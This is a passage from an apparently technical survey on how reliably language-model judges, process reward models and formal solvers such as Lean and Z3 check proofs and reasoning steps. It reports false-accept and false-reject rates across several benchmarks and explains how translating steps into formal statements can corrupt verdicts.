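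The same researchers tried to use GPT-5 to grade proofs automatically. They had GPT-OSS write 48 candidate proofs for two of the hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, a false-accept rate of 14.6%. Its accuracy was therefore 41/48, or 85.4%, though the paper prints 87.2%. Neither giving GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgements solved the problem. The 95% interval for the false-accept rate is roughly 7% to 27%, which is probably too narrow because the proofs cover only two problems.

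False accepts also limit what a system can gain by trying again. In *best-of-N* selection, a generator writes N solutions and a checker chooses one. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, α the false-accept rate and β the false-reject rate. If the checker picks at random among the solutions it accepts, then with enough solutions its chance of picking a correct one approaches

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

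Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove two special cases. If the checker never rejects a correct solution, the limit is p / (p + (1 − p)α), where p is the share of solutions that are correct and α is the checker's false-accept rate. This is below 1 whenever α is above zero. If the checker never accepts a wrong solution, the limit is 1 as long as it accepts some correct ones. For example, if 5% of solutions are correct and the checker accepts all of them, GPT-5's false-accept rate of 14.6% would limit the chance of ending with a correct solution to about 26%, however many solutions the generator writes. With a false-accept rate of 1%, the limit would be about 84%.

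False rejects do more harm when the checker also makes false accepts. In the first of these examples, a false-reject rate of 50% would lower the limit from 26% to 15%. A strict checker helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong solutions than of the correct ones.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search system that accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements favour it, because a false accept ends the search with an invalid proof, while a false reject only delays it. On the test set, this rule gave a false-accept rate of about 1%. Requiring only 14 favourable judgements raised the rate to 17%, and for each additional correct proof the system accepted, it also accepted an incorrect one.

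### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

A false-accept rate measured on one model's mistakes can be far too low for another's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and checkers, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions testing knowledge or verbal reasoning. Each checker read a solution, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers scored each verdict by whether the solution's final answer matched the known one, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

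Stronger generators tend to fail on harder problems, which could make their errors look harder to catch than they are. The researchers therefore kept only problems on which every generator produced at least one wrong solution. They drew one wrong solution per problem from each generator and averaged the results over eight random draws.

Checkers were still much more likely to accept wrong solutions from stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Nearly all the checkers showed this pattern in all three subjects. Case studies suggested that this was because weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. To catch such a mistake, the checker has to find one invalid step among mostly valid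 ones.

Harder problems mainly increased false rejects and had no consistent effect on false accepts. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On harder problems, their own answers were more likely to be wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions.

The same study found that better problem-solvers were generally better checkers, but this depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with the checker's own ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected, so guessing would score 50%. The figures for individual models are now out of date, but the generator's effect on checking is still a good reason to measure again after every upgrade. A checker that caught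 most of the old generator's errors may miss most of the errors the new one makes.

A checker can accept wrong proofs even when it is stronger than the generator. GPT-5 accepted 7 of the 48 wrong proofs written by GPT-OSS, a considerably weaker model.

### Results on newer models

Newer models are still unreliable at checking advanced proofs, and they differ in whether they lean toward accepting wrong proofs or rejecting correct ones. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 university-level proofs written by models, marking every error and separating fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. *FaithSieve* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on two other sets, one of Olympiad proofs and one of university proofs. The rates below are for whole proofs.

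| Checker | Proofs | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | Kong and colleagues | 27% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kong and colleagues | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kong and colleagues | 51% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kong and colleagues | 62% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4, one direct prompt | Olympiad | 4% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, one direct prompt | University | 6% | 17% |

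The choice of proofs probably explains much of the gap between 4% and 27% for two closely related GPT models. Kong and colleagues ran a smaller model several times on each candidate proof and discarded those that got the same verdict every time, leaving mostly proofs that were hard to judge. This makes the comparison between checkers demanding, but it probably overstates how often they fail on ordinary proofs.

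In other ways these figures overstate the checkers' reliability. The table gives a checker full credit for rejecting a bad proof even when its reason is wrong. When Kong and colleagues also required a sound explanation that matched the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's failure rate on invalid proofs rose from 27% to 45%. *FaithSieve* found a similar problem with its own method, which gives GPT-5.4 formal evidence. The method caught 189 of the 197 wrong Olympiad proofs but gave the wrong location for the first error in 43 of them. To repair a chain or reward its good steps, a developer also needs to know where the error is.

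A checker can match the human pass rate and still make many mistakes. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 model-written proofs of 272 university problems, and seven model judges graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest match of the seven. But DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of the wrong proofs (its false-accept rate) and rejected 12.3% of the correct ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in its pass rate. The false-accept rate was 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick.

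The direction of the error also varied by subject. Several judges gave higher scores than the experts did in combinatorics but lower scores in complex analysis, where human graders let authors omit standard steps. An error rate averaged over ten subjects can therefore differ from the rate in each of them.

The most recent results on labels for individual steps come from Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*. They asked Claude models to write proofs in which each English sentence came with its Lean equivalent. The models could not see Lean's response. Lean then found the first step that failed, and another model call judged whether the error was in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. If it was in the mathematics, they labelled that step and every later one "incorrect", even if a later step was valid.

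The test set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs. Claude Opus 5 labelled every step as Lean had in 80% of the proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 78%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 75% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72%. A single wrong label makes the whole proof count as a failure, so the models' error rates per step could be much lower than the 20% to 28% of proofs they failed. The measure also combines false accepts with false rejects.

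Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of the 30 sound in each class. The researchers think most of these were correct steps whose Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. All four models also disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs. Independent mistakes would produce fewer than one such proof on average, so either the models tend to make the same mistakes or many of those labels are wrong.

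### Process reward models

A *process reward model* is a model trained to score the steps of a solution. Developers use the scores to choose among solutions, to guide a generator as it writes, or to reward good reasoning in training. They can also set a cut-off score to decide whether to accept or reject each step. Agrawal and colleagues collected the following results for single steps on PRMBench, a benchmark for process reward models. The results include GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, for comparison.

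| Model | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.6% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

Most of these models rate plausible steps too highly. Agrawal and colleagues trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human-labelled solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. In standard training, the model predicts each step's label separately, so when a step is hard to judge, "correct" is usually the better guess. GenPRM-7B is an exception and rejects almost half of the correct steps.

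Their remedy is to train the model on pairs of next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same beginning of a solution. The model learns to score the correct step higher. To get more pairs, they also use later steps from the same solution as incorrect examples. Such a step may be true but comes too early, like writing down the roots of an equation before simplifying it. The method lowered the false-accept rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, so the model still accepts almost half of the wrong steps. Training on steps that come too early may also teach the model to reject valid shortcuts, so its false-reject rate should be measured too.

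Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues show how little a checker helps with selection when it accepts too many wrong proofs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K and had it choose among proofs of Olympiad problems. About 30% of the proofs were correct, but the model accepted about 79%, so it must have accepted at least 70% of the wrong ones. When it chose among 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The same base model trained on labels from Lean did slightly better, at 35.9%.

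Many language-model checkers accept too many wrong answers, but not all do. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They also cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in the second test were deliberately corrupted, so the 2.0% may not hold for natural mistakes.

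### Which errors model checkers miss

Language models used as checkers find contradictions more easily than omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, started with sound chains of reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures. They removed a necessary premise or step from some chains, added a contradiction to others, and added an invented detail to a third group. Six models then looked for errors. They caught 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the invented details and only 30–68% of the omissions, depending on the model. People also caught more of the contradictions (69%) than of the omissions (39%).

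A checker can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to notice an omission it has to work out what the step needs and then see that it is missing. Language models are good at filling in missing information, which makes them useful for reading text but can also make them miss a gap. The exact rates for moral reasoning about pictures may not apply to mathematical proof, which is a very different task.

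Repeated checking did not make the checker as reliable on omissions as on contradictions. In a smaller test with five calls per chain, it identified every contradiction in all five calls, but only 42% of the omissions in at least one call. Rejecting a chain after any single objection would not have helped catch the other omissions.

The checker found more omissions when asked about them specifically. With a general prompt, it found 31% of them, and with a prompt that listed the types of error, it found 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. Almost any explanation leaves something out, so a checker told to look for gaps will find them even in sound chains.

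Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. Of the invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, a circular argument or a false claim. Another 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument or a reference to the wrong earlier step. These counts don't show which errors are hardest to catch, since faulty reasoning may be the most common kind. GPT-5.5 rejected 94 of the 95 valid proofs because it was too strict, often over omissions that mathematicians conventionally allow. It rarely made structural errors in proofs it wrote itself, so a model that avoids an error in its own work may still miss it in someone else's.

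False premises can also get past a checker when the argument built on them looks orderly. In *QEDBench*, human graders took marks off for false premises, missing assumptions and proofs that had little to do with the question, while model judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. In one algorithms problem, the model-written proofs assumed a graph was finite because that made their induction work, although the problem allowed infinite graphs. Every later step of such a proof can be valid, so the checker has to compare the proof with the original problem, as in the First Proof test, to catch the mistake.

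## Translating steps for a solver or proof assistant

Language models often overlook a missing premise when they check a step, but a formal checker can use only the formulas it receives. It will reject a sensible step if nobody has written down a premise that every reader takes for granted, so much of the work in formal checking is deciding what to write down.

### One step from English to verdict

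Suppose a school's rules allow a child's parent to sign the child's consent form. A model writes: "Bob is Charlie's father, so Bob may sign Charlie's form." The step relies on an unstated premise, that a father is a parent. The formalizer first sorts the material into three parts:

- **Context**, from the question or earlier steps: Bob is Charlie's father, and a child's parent may sign the child's form.
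- **Background assumption**, from common knowledge: a father is a parent.
- **Conclusion**: Bob may sign Charlie's form.

It then chooses names for the people and relations, and writes everything as formulas. The symbol ∀ means "for all", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

1. Father(bob, charlie)
2. ∀x ∀y: Parent(x, y) → MaySign(x, y)
3. ∀x ∀y: Father(x, y) → Parent(x, y)
4. ¬MaySign(bob, charlie)

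Lines 1 and 2 are the context, line 3 is the background assumption, and line 4 denies the conclusion. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, line 3 looks like this:

`(assert (forall ((x Person) (y Person)) (=> (father x y) (parent x y))))`

The solver searches for a situation in which all four lines are true. None exists, because lines 1 and 3 imply that Bob is a parent, and line 2 then implies that he may sign, which contradicts line 4. The solver returns `unsat` ("unsatisfiable"), which means that the conclusion follows.

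Without line 3, the solver returns `sat` and describes a situation in which Bob is Charlie's father but not his parent, and isn't allowed to sign. "Father" and "Parent" are arbitrary labels to a solver, and nothing in the remaining lines connects them, so the conclusion no longer follows. It doesn't contradict the premises either, since the solver also returns `sat` if line 4 asserts the conclusion instead of denying it.

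The two queries together have four possible results:

| Premises with conclusion denied | Premises with conclusion asserted | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | The conclusion follows |
| Possible | Impossible | The premises contradict the conclusion |
| Possible | Possible | The premises leave the conclusion open |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict one another, so the result is worthless |

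A solver can also return `unknown`, for example when it runs out of time.

When the premises don't entail the conclusion, the solver returns `sat` whether the translation lacks a premise or the step itself is wrong. A person can look at the counterexample to tell which. A father who isn't a parent is impossible, so the translation must lack a premise. If the step had been "Bob is Charlie's uncle, so Bob may sign", the counterexample would be an uncle who isn't a parent. Many uncles aren't parents, so the step would be wrong.

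Adding assumptions can also make bad steps pass. The uncle step would pass if the formalizer added "an uncle is a parent", and any step would pass if the formalizer added the assumption that its premises imply its conclusion. In an automatic system, a language model usually decides which assumptions are acceptable. In the three systems described below, "(model)" marks each stage where a language model or other neural network makes a decision, and "(rules)" marks each stage where a program follows fixed rules.

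### Safe: four states instead of a score

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, check solutions to mathematics problems with Lean:

1. A language model splits the solution into steps, under instructions not to correct anything. (model)
2. GPT-4o decides whether each step needs a check. Its prompt exempts simple steps but requires a check of every numerical operation. (model)
3. For the remaining steps, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem that would support the step, and chooses which earlier facts to use as hypotheses. (model)
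4. Lean tests whether the theorem is well formed. GPT-4o has up to three attempts. (rules)
5. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model that writes Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. (model)
6. Lean checks each proof. (rules)

In the solution to one problem, where n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) "becomes" (4)(6)(1). GPT-4o translated this step as a theorem that the two products leave the same remainder when divided by 7, with n ≡ 2 (mod 7) as its hypothesis, and the prover found a proof.

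Each step ends in one of four states. The table is based on 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 MATH problems.

| State | Share of all steps | Of these, share in solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 57% | 57% |
| Translated but not proved | 13% | 40% |
| No usable translation | 6% | 49% |
| No check required, according to GPT-4o | 23% | 44% |

Overall, 51% of the steps came from solutions with a right answer, so the states carry some information about the answer, but not much. The states don't give a false-accept or false-reject rate, because a solution with a wrong answer can contain many correct steps and the study has no expert labels for single steps. The exempted steps are a possible gap, since more than half came from solutions with wrong answers and no formal checker tested them.

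Safe has no state for a refuted step. "Not proved" covers both false theorems and true ones that the prover failed to prove, and the number of unproved true theorems depends on how many attempts the prover makes. It proved 19,361 of the 30,809 theorems (63%) with one attempt per theorem and 25,417 (82%) with 32 attempts, so a single-attempt system would have left about 6,000 provable theorems in the "not proved" group.

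Translation mistakes add to that group. In one worked example in GPT-4o's prompt, the English step sets x = 2 but the Lean version sets x = 3, so the theorem is false even though the English step is correct.

Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution over one unproved step. A small neural network takes the sequence of states as input, without the text, and gives the solution a score between 0 and 1 (model). The network learned how much weight to give each state from about 2,000 solutions with known final answers. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model (model) and picks the solution with the best combined score out of five.

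On 500 MATH problems, a single solution from Llama 3.1 was right 49.1% of the time. Choosing among five solutions by the states alone raised this to 55.1%. The best process reward model alone reached 58.1%, and Safe's combination reached 60.0%. A perfect choice would have reached 70.8%, the share of problems with at least one right solution among the five. Safe's gain over the best reward model was smaller for GPT-4o's solutions, where it reached 80.4% compared with 79.8%. On college-level problems, one reward model did slightly better than Safe at choosing among GPT-4o's solutions.

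### VeriCoT: a list of premises to accept

Lean comes with a large library of mathematical definitions, but there is nothing similar for tax law or medicine, so the formalizer has to invent a vocabulary. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do this and the solver Z3 to check the result:

1. Claude translates the step into SMT-LIB, reusing terms from earlier steps and adding new ones where necessary. If this fails after three rounds, the step is *untranslatable*. (model)
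2. Z3 tests whether the established formulas imply the step or contradict it. (rules)
3. If they do neither, Claude proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense, and translates them. (model)
4. Z3 discards any premise that conflicts with the established formulas and tests whether the rest make the step follow. If they don't, the step is *ungrounded*. (rules)
5. A language model can then judge whether the document supports the premises taken from it, and whether the commonsense premises are acceptable. This stage is optional. (model)

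A chain passes only if every step follows. The system also lists the premises in ordinary English, so readers can see what they must accept in order to accept the chain.

In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for a benefit, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. One step is that Charlie is at most 18 that year. No established formula connects his age with his birth year, so Claude adds the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

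Contrary to the paper, this premise would not contradict a false claim that Charlie is at most 15. The premise sets only an upper limit, and an age of 14 satisfies both statements, so Z3 would neither prove nor refute the claim. To refute it, Z3 would need a further premise, that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one. Even a plainly wrong step can remain undecided if the premises are incomplete.

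The test used 400 ProofWriter puzzles made of invented facts and rules, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 tax law questions from the SARA dataset. Feng and colleagues report how many chains passed and how many of those had the right answer. The last two columns below give error rates for whole chains, calculated from these figures by counting a chain as correct if its final answer is right.

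| Questions | Chains passed | Wrong-answer chains accepted | Right-answer chains rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45% | 11% | 44% |
| BioASQ | 25% | 21% | 74% |
| SARA | 15% | 10% | 83% |

On BioASQ, the check accepted 26% of chains with right answers and 21% of chains with wrong ones, so it hardly separated the two. Some of the rejected chains with right answers probably contained bad steps, so the last column overstates how often the system rejects valid reasoning.

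Without stage 3, hundreds of chains lacked premises such as "a father is a parent", and the pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA.

Any failed step fails the whole chain, whatever the reason. The most common reason was "ungrounded", a label that can cover false claims as well as unsupported ones. In a ProofWriter puzzle, one step drew a correct conclusion from the fact that a mouse eats a tiger, but added that nothing else in the puzzle eats anything. This was false, because a rabbit eats a dog, yet the system marked it as ungrounded. An "untranslatable" step can be harmless. A tax-law chain failed because it said there "might be jurisdictional implications", and the system could not express a mere possibility.

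When Claude received the error reports and revised its chains, pass rates rose to 60% on ProofWriter, 33% on BioASQ and 25% on SARA. Final accuracy changed by less than two points on each set, and on ProofWriter it fell. In the tax-law example, Claude made the chain pass by deleting the untranslatable remark. Pass rates can therefore rise because chains become easier to translate, even if the reasoning doesn't improve.

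The added premises are a weak point too. A language model judged 84% of the commonsense premises acceptable on SARA, 91% on ProofWriter and 93% on BioASQ. If the judge was right, 7% to 16% of the premises, depending on the dataset, should not have been used. Z3 can reject a bad premise only if it conflicts with another formula.

### LogicTrack: checking while the model writes

Safe and VeriCoT wait for a complete chain. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) check each step as soon as the generator writes it, so that the generator can replace a bad step before building on it:

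1. The generator writes a step in three parts: premises, explanation and derived fact. The explanation is for links such as "a father is a parent". (model)
2. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into SMT-LIB. (model)
3. Z3 tests whether the derived fact follows and whether the premises contradict it. (rules)
4. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the premises and explanation fit the original question, and whether any added common knowledge is acceptable. It has instructions to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts. (model)
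5. A formula turns these results into a score. (rules)

The score is λF + (1 − λ)V, where λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. F is 1 if the premises and explanation pass the fourth stage and are consistent with one another, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if Z3 proves the step, and 0 if Z3 refutes it or there is no well-formed translation. If Z3 can't decide the step, V is a constant α between 0 and 1, because the step may still be correct.

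The system accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the chain's average is at least 0.5. With equal weights, an undecided step with acceptable premises would score 0.5 + 0.5α, so it would need an α of at least 0.6 to reach 0.8. Otherwise, the generator receives an error report and tries again. After two failed attempts, the system uses the highest-scoring candidate, so a finished chain can still contain steps that failed.

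Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of questions and compared each model's ordinary chains with its chains under LogicTrack. The table shows some of the results, including the largest drops in accuracy.

| Model and questions | Unverified steps | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, FOLIO (expert-written logic problems) | 75.6% → 27.8% | 79.3% → 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SARA | 55.0% → 68.4% | 77.9% → 77.2% |
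| GPT-4o-mini, SARA | 32.6% → 10.8% | 60.3% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LogiQA (logical reading comprehension) | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASC (science questions) | 44.7% → 16.3% | 84.9% → 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all eight sets | 62.7% → 54.8% | 81.0% → 81.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all eight sets | 37.3% → 19.0% | 70.7% → 78.5% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 56 combinations of model and question set, stayed the same in 9 and fell in 18. All seven models improved at least slightly overall, but between 19% and 55% of their steps were still unverified.

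"Unverified" combines refuted steps, undecided steps and steps without a usable translation, so these shares don't show how many steps were wrong. One entry reached 100% because Qwen2.5-7B answered the QASC questions without writing any steps.

A fall in the unverified share is also weak evidence of better reasoning, because the checker that measures it helps to choose the steps. The generator tries again whenever GPT-4o-mini's translation fails, so it may respond to the error reports by writing sentences that translate easily. On LogiQA, GPT-4o-mini's unverified share fell by 30 points while its accuracy fell by 7 points. The study has no labels from human experts to show whether the steps had improved.

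The solver was not essential to the gain in accuracy on SARA. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 73.2% when the score used only Z3's verdicts, and to 71.0% when it used only the language model's judgement of the premises. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the language model's judgement alone (64.0%) than with Z3's verdicts alone (62.5%). The chance to retry a step probably accounts for much of the improvement in both cases.

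### Why "not proved" differs from "wrong"

A step can go unproved because it is wrong, because the formalizer left out a background assumption or mistranslated a sentence, or because the prover stopped too soon. Only the first is an error by the generator. If a system records every unproved step as an error, its false-reject rate also measures the weaknesses of the formalizer and prover.

Suppose a formal checker receives translations of 900 correct steps and 100 wrong ones. It proves 720 of the correct steps, refutes 10 and leaves 170 undecided. Of the wrong steps, it proves 5, refutes 45 and leaves 50 undecided. The error rates depend heavily on what happens to the undecided steps:

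| Undecided steps count as | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5% | 20% |
| Accepted | 55% | 1% |
| Left out of the calculation | 10% | 1% |

The good results in the last row, on both measures, describe only 78% of the steps. The error rates mean little unless this share, the *coverage*, appears next to them. Rejecting undecided steps keeps false accepts low, but only about 11% of correct ten-step chains would pass in full if the outcomes are independent.

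*LeanSide* checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean, and marks a step as faulty if its prover can't verify the translation. Experts also labelled every step, which allows its error rate to be measured. Among correct steps with faithful translations, it wrongly marked 40 of 1,020 as faulty, a false-reject rate of 4%. The rate was higher for whole proofs, since each has several steps that could be wrongly rejected. *LeanSide* marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs (20%) as containing an error.

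Some of these rejections occurred because a student took an unusual approach for which the prover had no suitable lemmas. Others came from unstated conventions. A student might write P = UΣV without mentioning that the letters stand for matrices, and the formalizer could then treat them as real numbers. Of the wrong steps it translated faithfully, the system accepted only one. It had classified that step as a repetition of a known fact, and it does not check such steps, so the exemption in Safe carries the same risk.

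Systems even define "refuted" differently. Cornish and colleagues search for both a proof and a disproof of each step, and count a step as refuted if the prover can establish a single counterexample. LogicTrack requires the premises to imply that the conclusion is false. If the father step lacked its background assumption, the search for a counterexample could refute it while LogicTrack would leave it undecided, but neither result would show that the English sentence was wrong.

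Language-model checkers can also use a third verdict. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* labels steps as verified, open or flawed. A step stays open if it uses a fact that the agent can neither establish by direct reasoning nor support with a proof or precise source.

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, go further and never count an unproved step against the generator. They had five recent models of different sizes, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, solve logic problems in steps that cite their premises. The models also translated each step for Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. Prover9 proved 93% of the steps across the three problem sets that allow "uncertain" as an answer, with a low of 85% on FOLIO. This is far better than most of LogicTrack's results, but the reason is unclear because the models, prompts and step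 formats all differ.

Coverage also depended on the size and type of step. Prover9 failed to prove 2.8% of steps that applied a single "if p, then q" rule, compared with 21.5% to 28.7% of steps that paraphrased a statement or combined several inferences. A generator that writes smaller steps may therefore get fewer undecided verdicts from the same prover.

Canoğlu and Qara keep the generator's answer if it is "true" or "false". If it is "uncertain", they use Prover9 to try to prove the hypothesis or its negation from the original premises and the proved steps. This corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. When they also included the unproved steps, 89 correct answers became wrong. Average accuracy over four sets of problems rose from 83.6% to 91.0%, but most of the gain came from giving the problem to a prover, since Prover9 reached 90.3% without any of the generator's steps.

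An unproved step is some evidence that a chain's answer is wrong. On ProofWriter, the models' answers were right 91% of the time when Prover9 had proved every step, and 66% when it had proved only some. The gap was smaller on the other two sets, at about 8 or 9 points. A developer can use unproved steps to rank chains or to decide which steps need another kind of check, but a failed proof doesn't show that the step is wrong.

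A proof can also mislead. In 41 of the 52 cases where Prover9 changed "uncertain" to a wrong answer, the translated premises contradicted one another, so it could prove anything. In some cases the formalizer had read an exclusive "either … or" as allowing both options. Testing the premises for consistency first, as LogicTrack does, can catch such contradictions, but not a mistranslation that leaves the premises consistent.

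## Checking that the translation says what the step said

Lean can check a proof correctly and still pass a wrong step if the formalizer changed the step's meaning. Cornish and colleagues give an example from a problem about a real number x with 3ˣ = 5. The correct next step is 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They changed the 45 to 51 and gave the step to Kimina, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean statements. Kimina wrote:

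`theorem my_favorite_theorem (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51`

The wrong number is still there, but the symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. The premise is therefore impossible, so any conclusion follows from it. A prover found this proof and Lean accepted it. If Kimina had written ℝ, for the real numbers, as it did when it translated the original step with 45, the theorem would have been false.

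### How a wrong step becomes a true theorem

A *faithful translation* keeps the original step's meaning, including any mistakes. Kimina's translation is a *silent correction*, which turns a wrong step into a true formal statement and so leads to a false accept. The opposite is *error induction*, which turns a correct step into a false statement and leads to a false reject. One correct step, for example, was that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 when a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1. A formalizer called Herald kept only the condition abc = 1, and the prover refuted the resulting statement with the values 1, −1 and −1.

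A translation can also change a step's meaning without changing whether the step is true, which Cornish and colleagues call semantic drift. In the extreme case, a formalizer could translate every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1. The formal checker's verdicts would all be right, but the checker would contribute nothing, because the formalizer would already have determined which steps were valid.

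"Silent correction" suggests that the formalizer replaces a mistake with the right answer, but often it doesn't. Cornish and colleagues collected these examples:

| Wrong step | Formal statement | Why Lean can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | StepFun, another trained formalizer, replaced the wrong number |
| A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | GPT-5.2 left out the segment |
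| Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = paid + cost, then change = paid + cost | Claude Opus 4.7 assumed the conclusion |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, for natural numbers n | Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both sides are 0 |
| Three equations for a, b and c, one of them wrong | Some numbers a, b and c satisfy these equations | Qwen Plus dropped the link to the original unknowns |

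A simple program can catch some of these cases by flagging a conclusion that also appears among the premises, an equation with the same expression on both sides, or a number in the sentence that is missing from the formal statement. A prover can also test whether the premises contradict one another, which would have exposed Kimina's mistake. But this test wrongly flags proofs by contradiction, which use contradictory premises on purpose. None of these tests would catch the equation about n, which has the right symbols and consistent premises.

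### How FaithformBench works

Cornish and colleagues built FaithformBench from pairs of correct and spoiled steps to find out how common these mistakes are. The correct steps come from 1,179 ProcessBench solutions that people had marked as error-free. GPT-5.2 split the solutions into steps and linked each step to the earlier ones it used. The researchers removed 2,298 steps that only introduce notation, such as "let x = 5", leaving 12,784.

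GPT-5.2 then wrote a wrong version of each step, under instructions to introduce a small, plausible error, such as a changed sign or bound, and keep the rest of the step the same. The formalizer under test translates both versions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a newer version of the prover in Safe, makes two attempts to prove each formal statement and its negation. Each translation is therefore proved, refuted or undecided, unless the formalizer produced nothing usable.

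With N pairs of steps, the benchmark calculates three rates:

- E = (correct steps that the prover refutes) / N
- C = (spoiled steps that the prover proves) / N
- T = (steps of either kind with no usable translation) / 2N

E measures error induction and C measures silent correction. C is also the false-accept rate of a checker that accepts only proved steps. E understates that checker's false-reject rate, because the checker also rejects correct steps that remain undecided or have no usable translation.

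The three rates combine into one score, U = E/2 + C/2 + T. Suppose the prover refutes 20 correct steps and proves 300 spoiled ones out of 1,000 pairs, and 120 of the 2,000 translations are unusable. Then E is 2%, C is 30%, T is 6%, and U is 1% + 15% + 6% = 22%.

U is a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations. A translation counts as unfaithful only if it is unusable or has the wrong truth value, so U leaves out semantic drift that causes neither problem. It also leaves out silent corrections that the prover fails to prove. A weak prover can therefore make a formalizer look more faithful than it is, but not less faithful.

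This reasoning requires nearly all the spoiled steps to be wrong. Three language models checked them and, on average, judged 97.8% of them wrong. People also labelled a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9%. In seven of the nine disagreements, the person judged the step wrong and GPT-5.2 did not, so the true share of changes that failed to make the step wrong is probably below 2.2%. Leaving out every doubtful pair changed each formalizer's U by at most 0.01 on all four problem sets.

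### Why the best trained formalizer corrected the most errors

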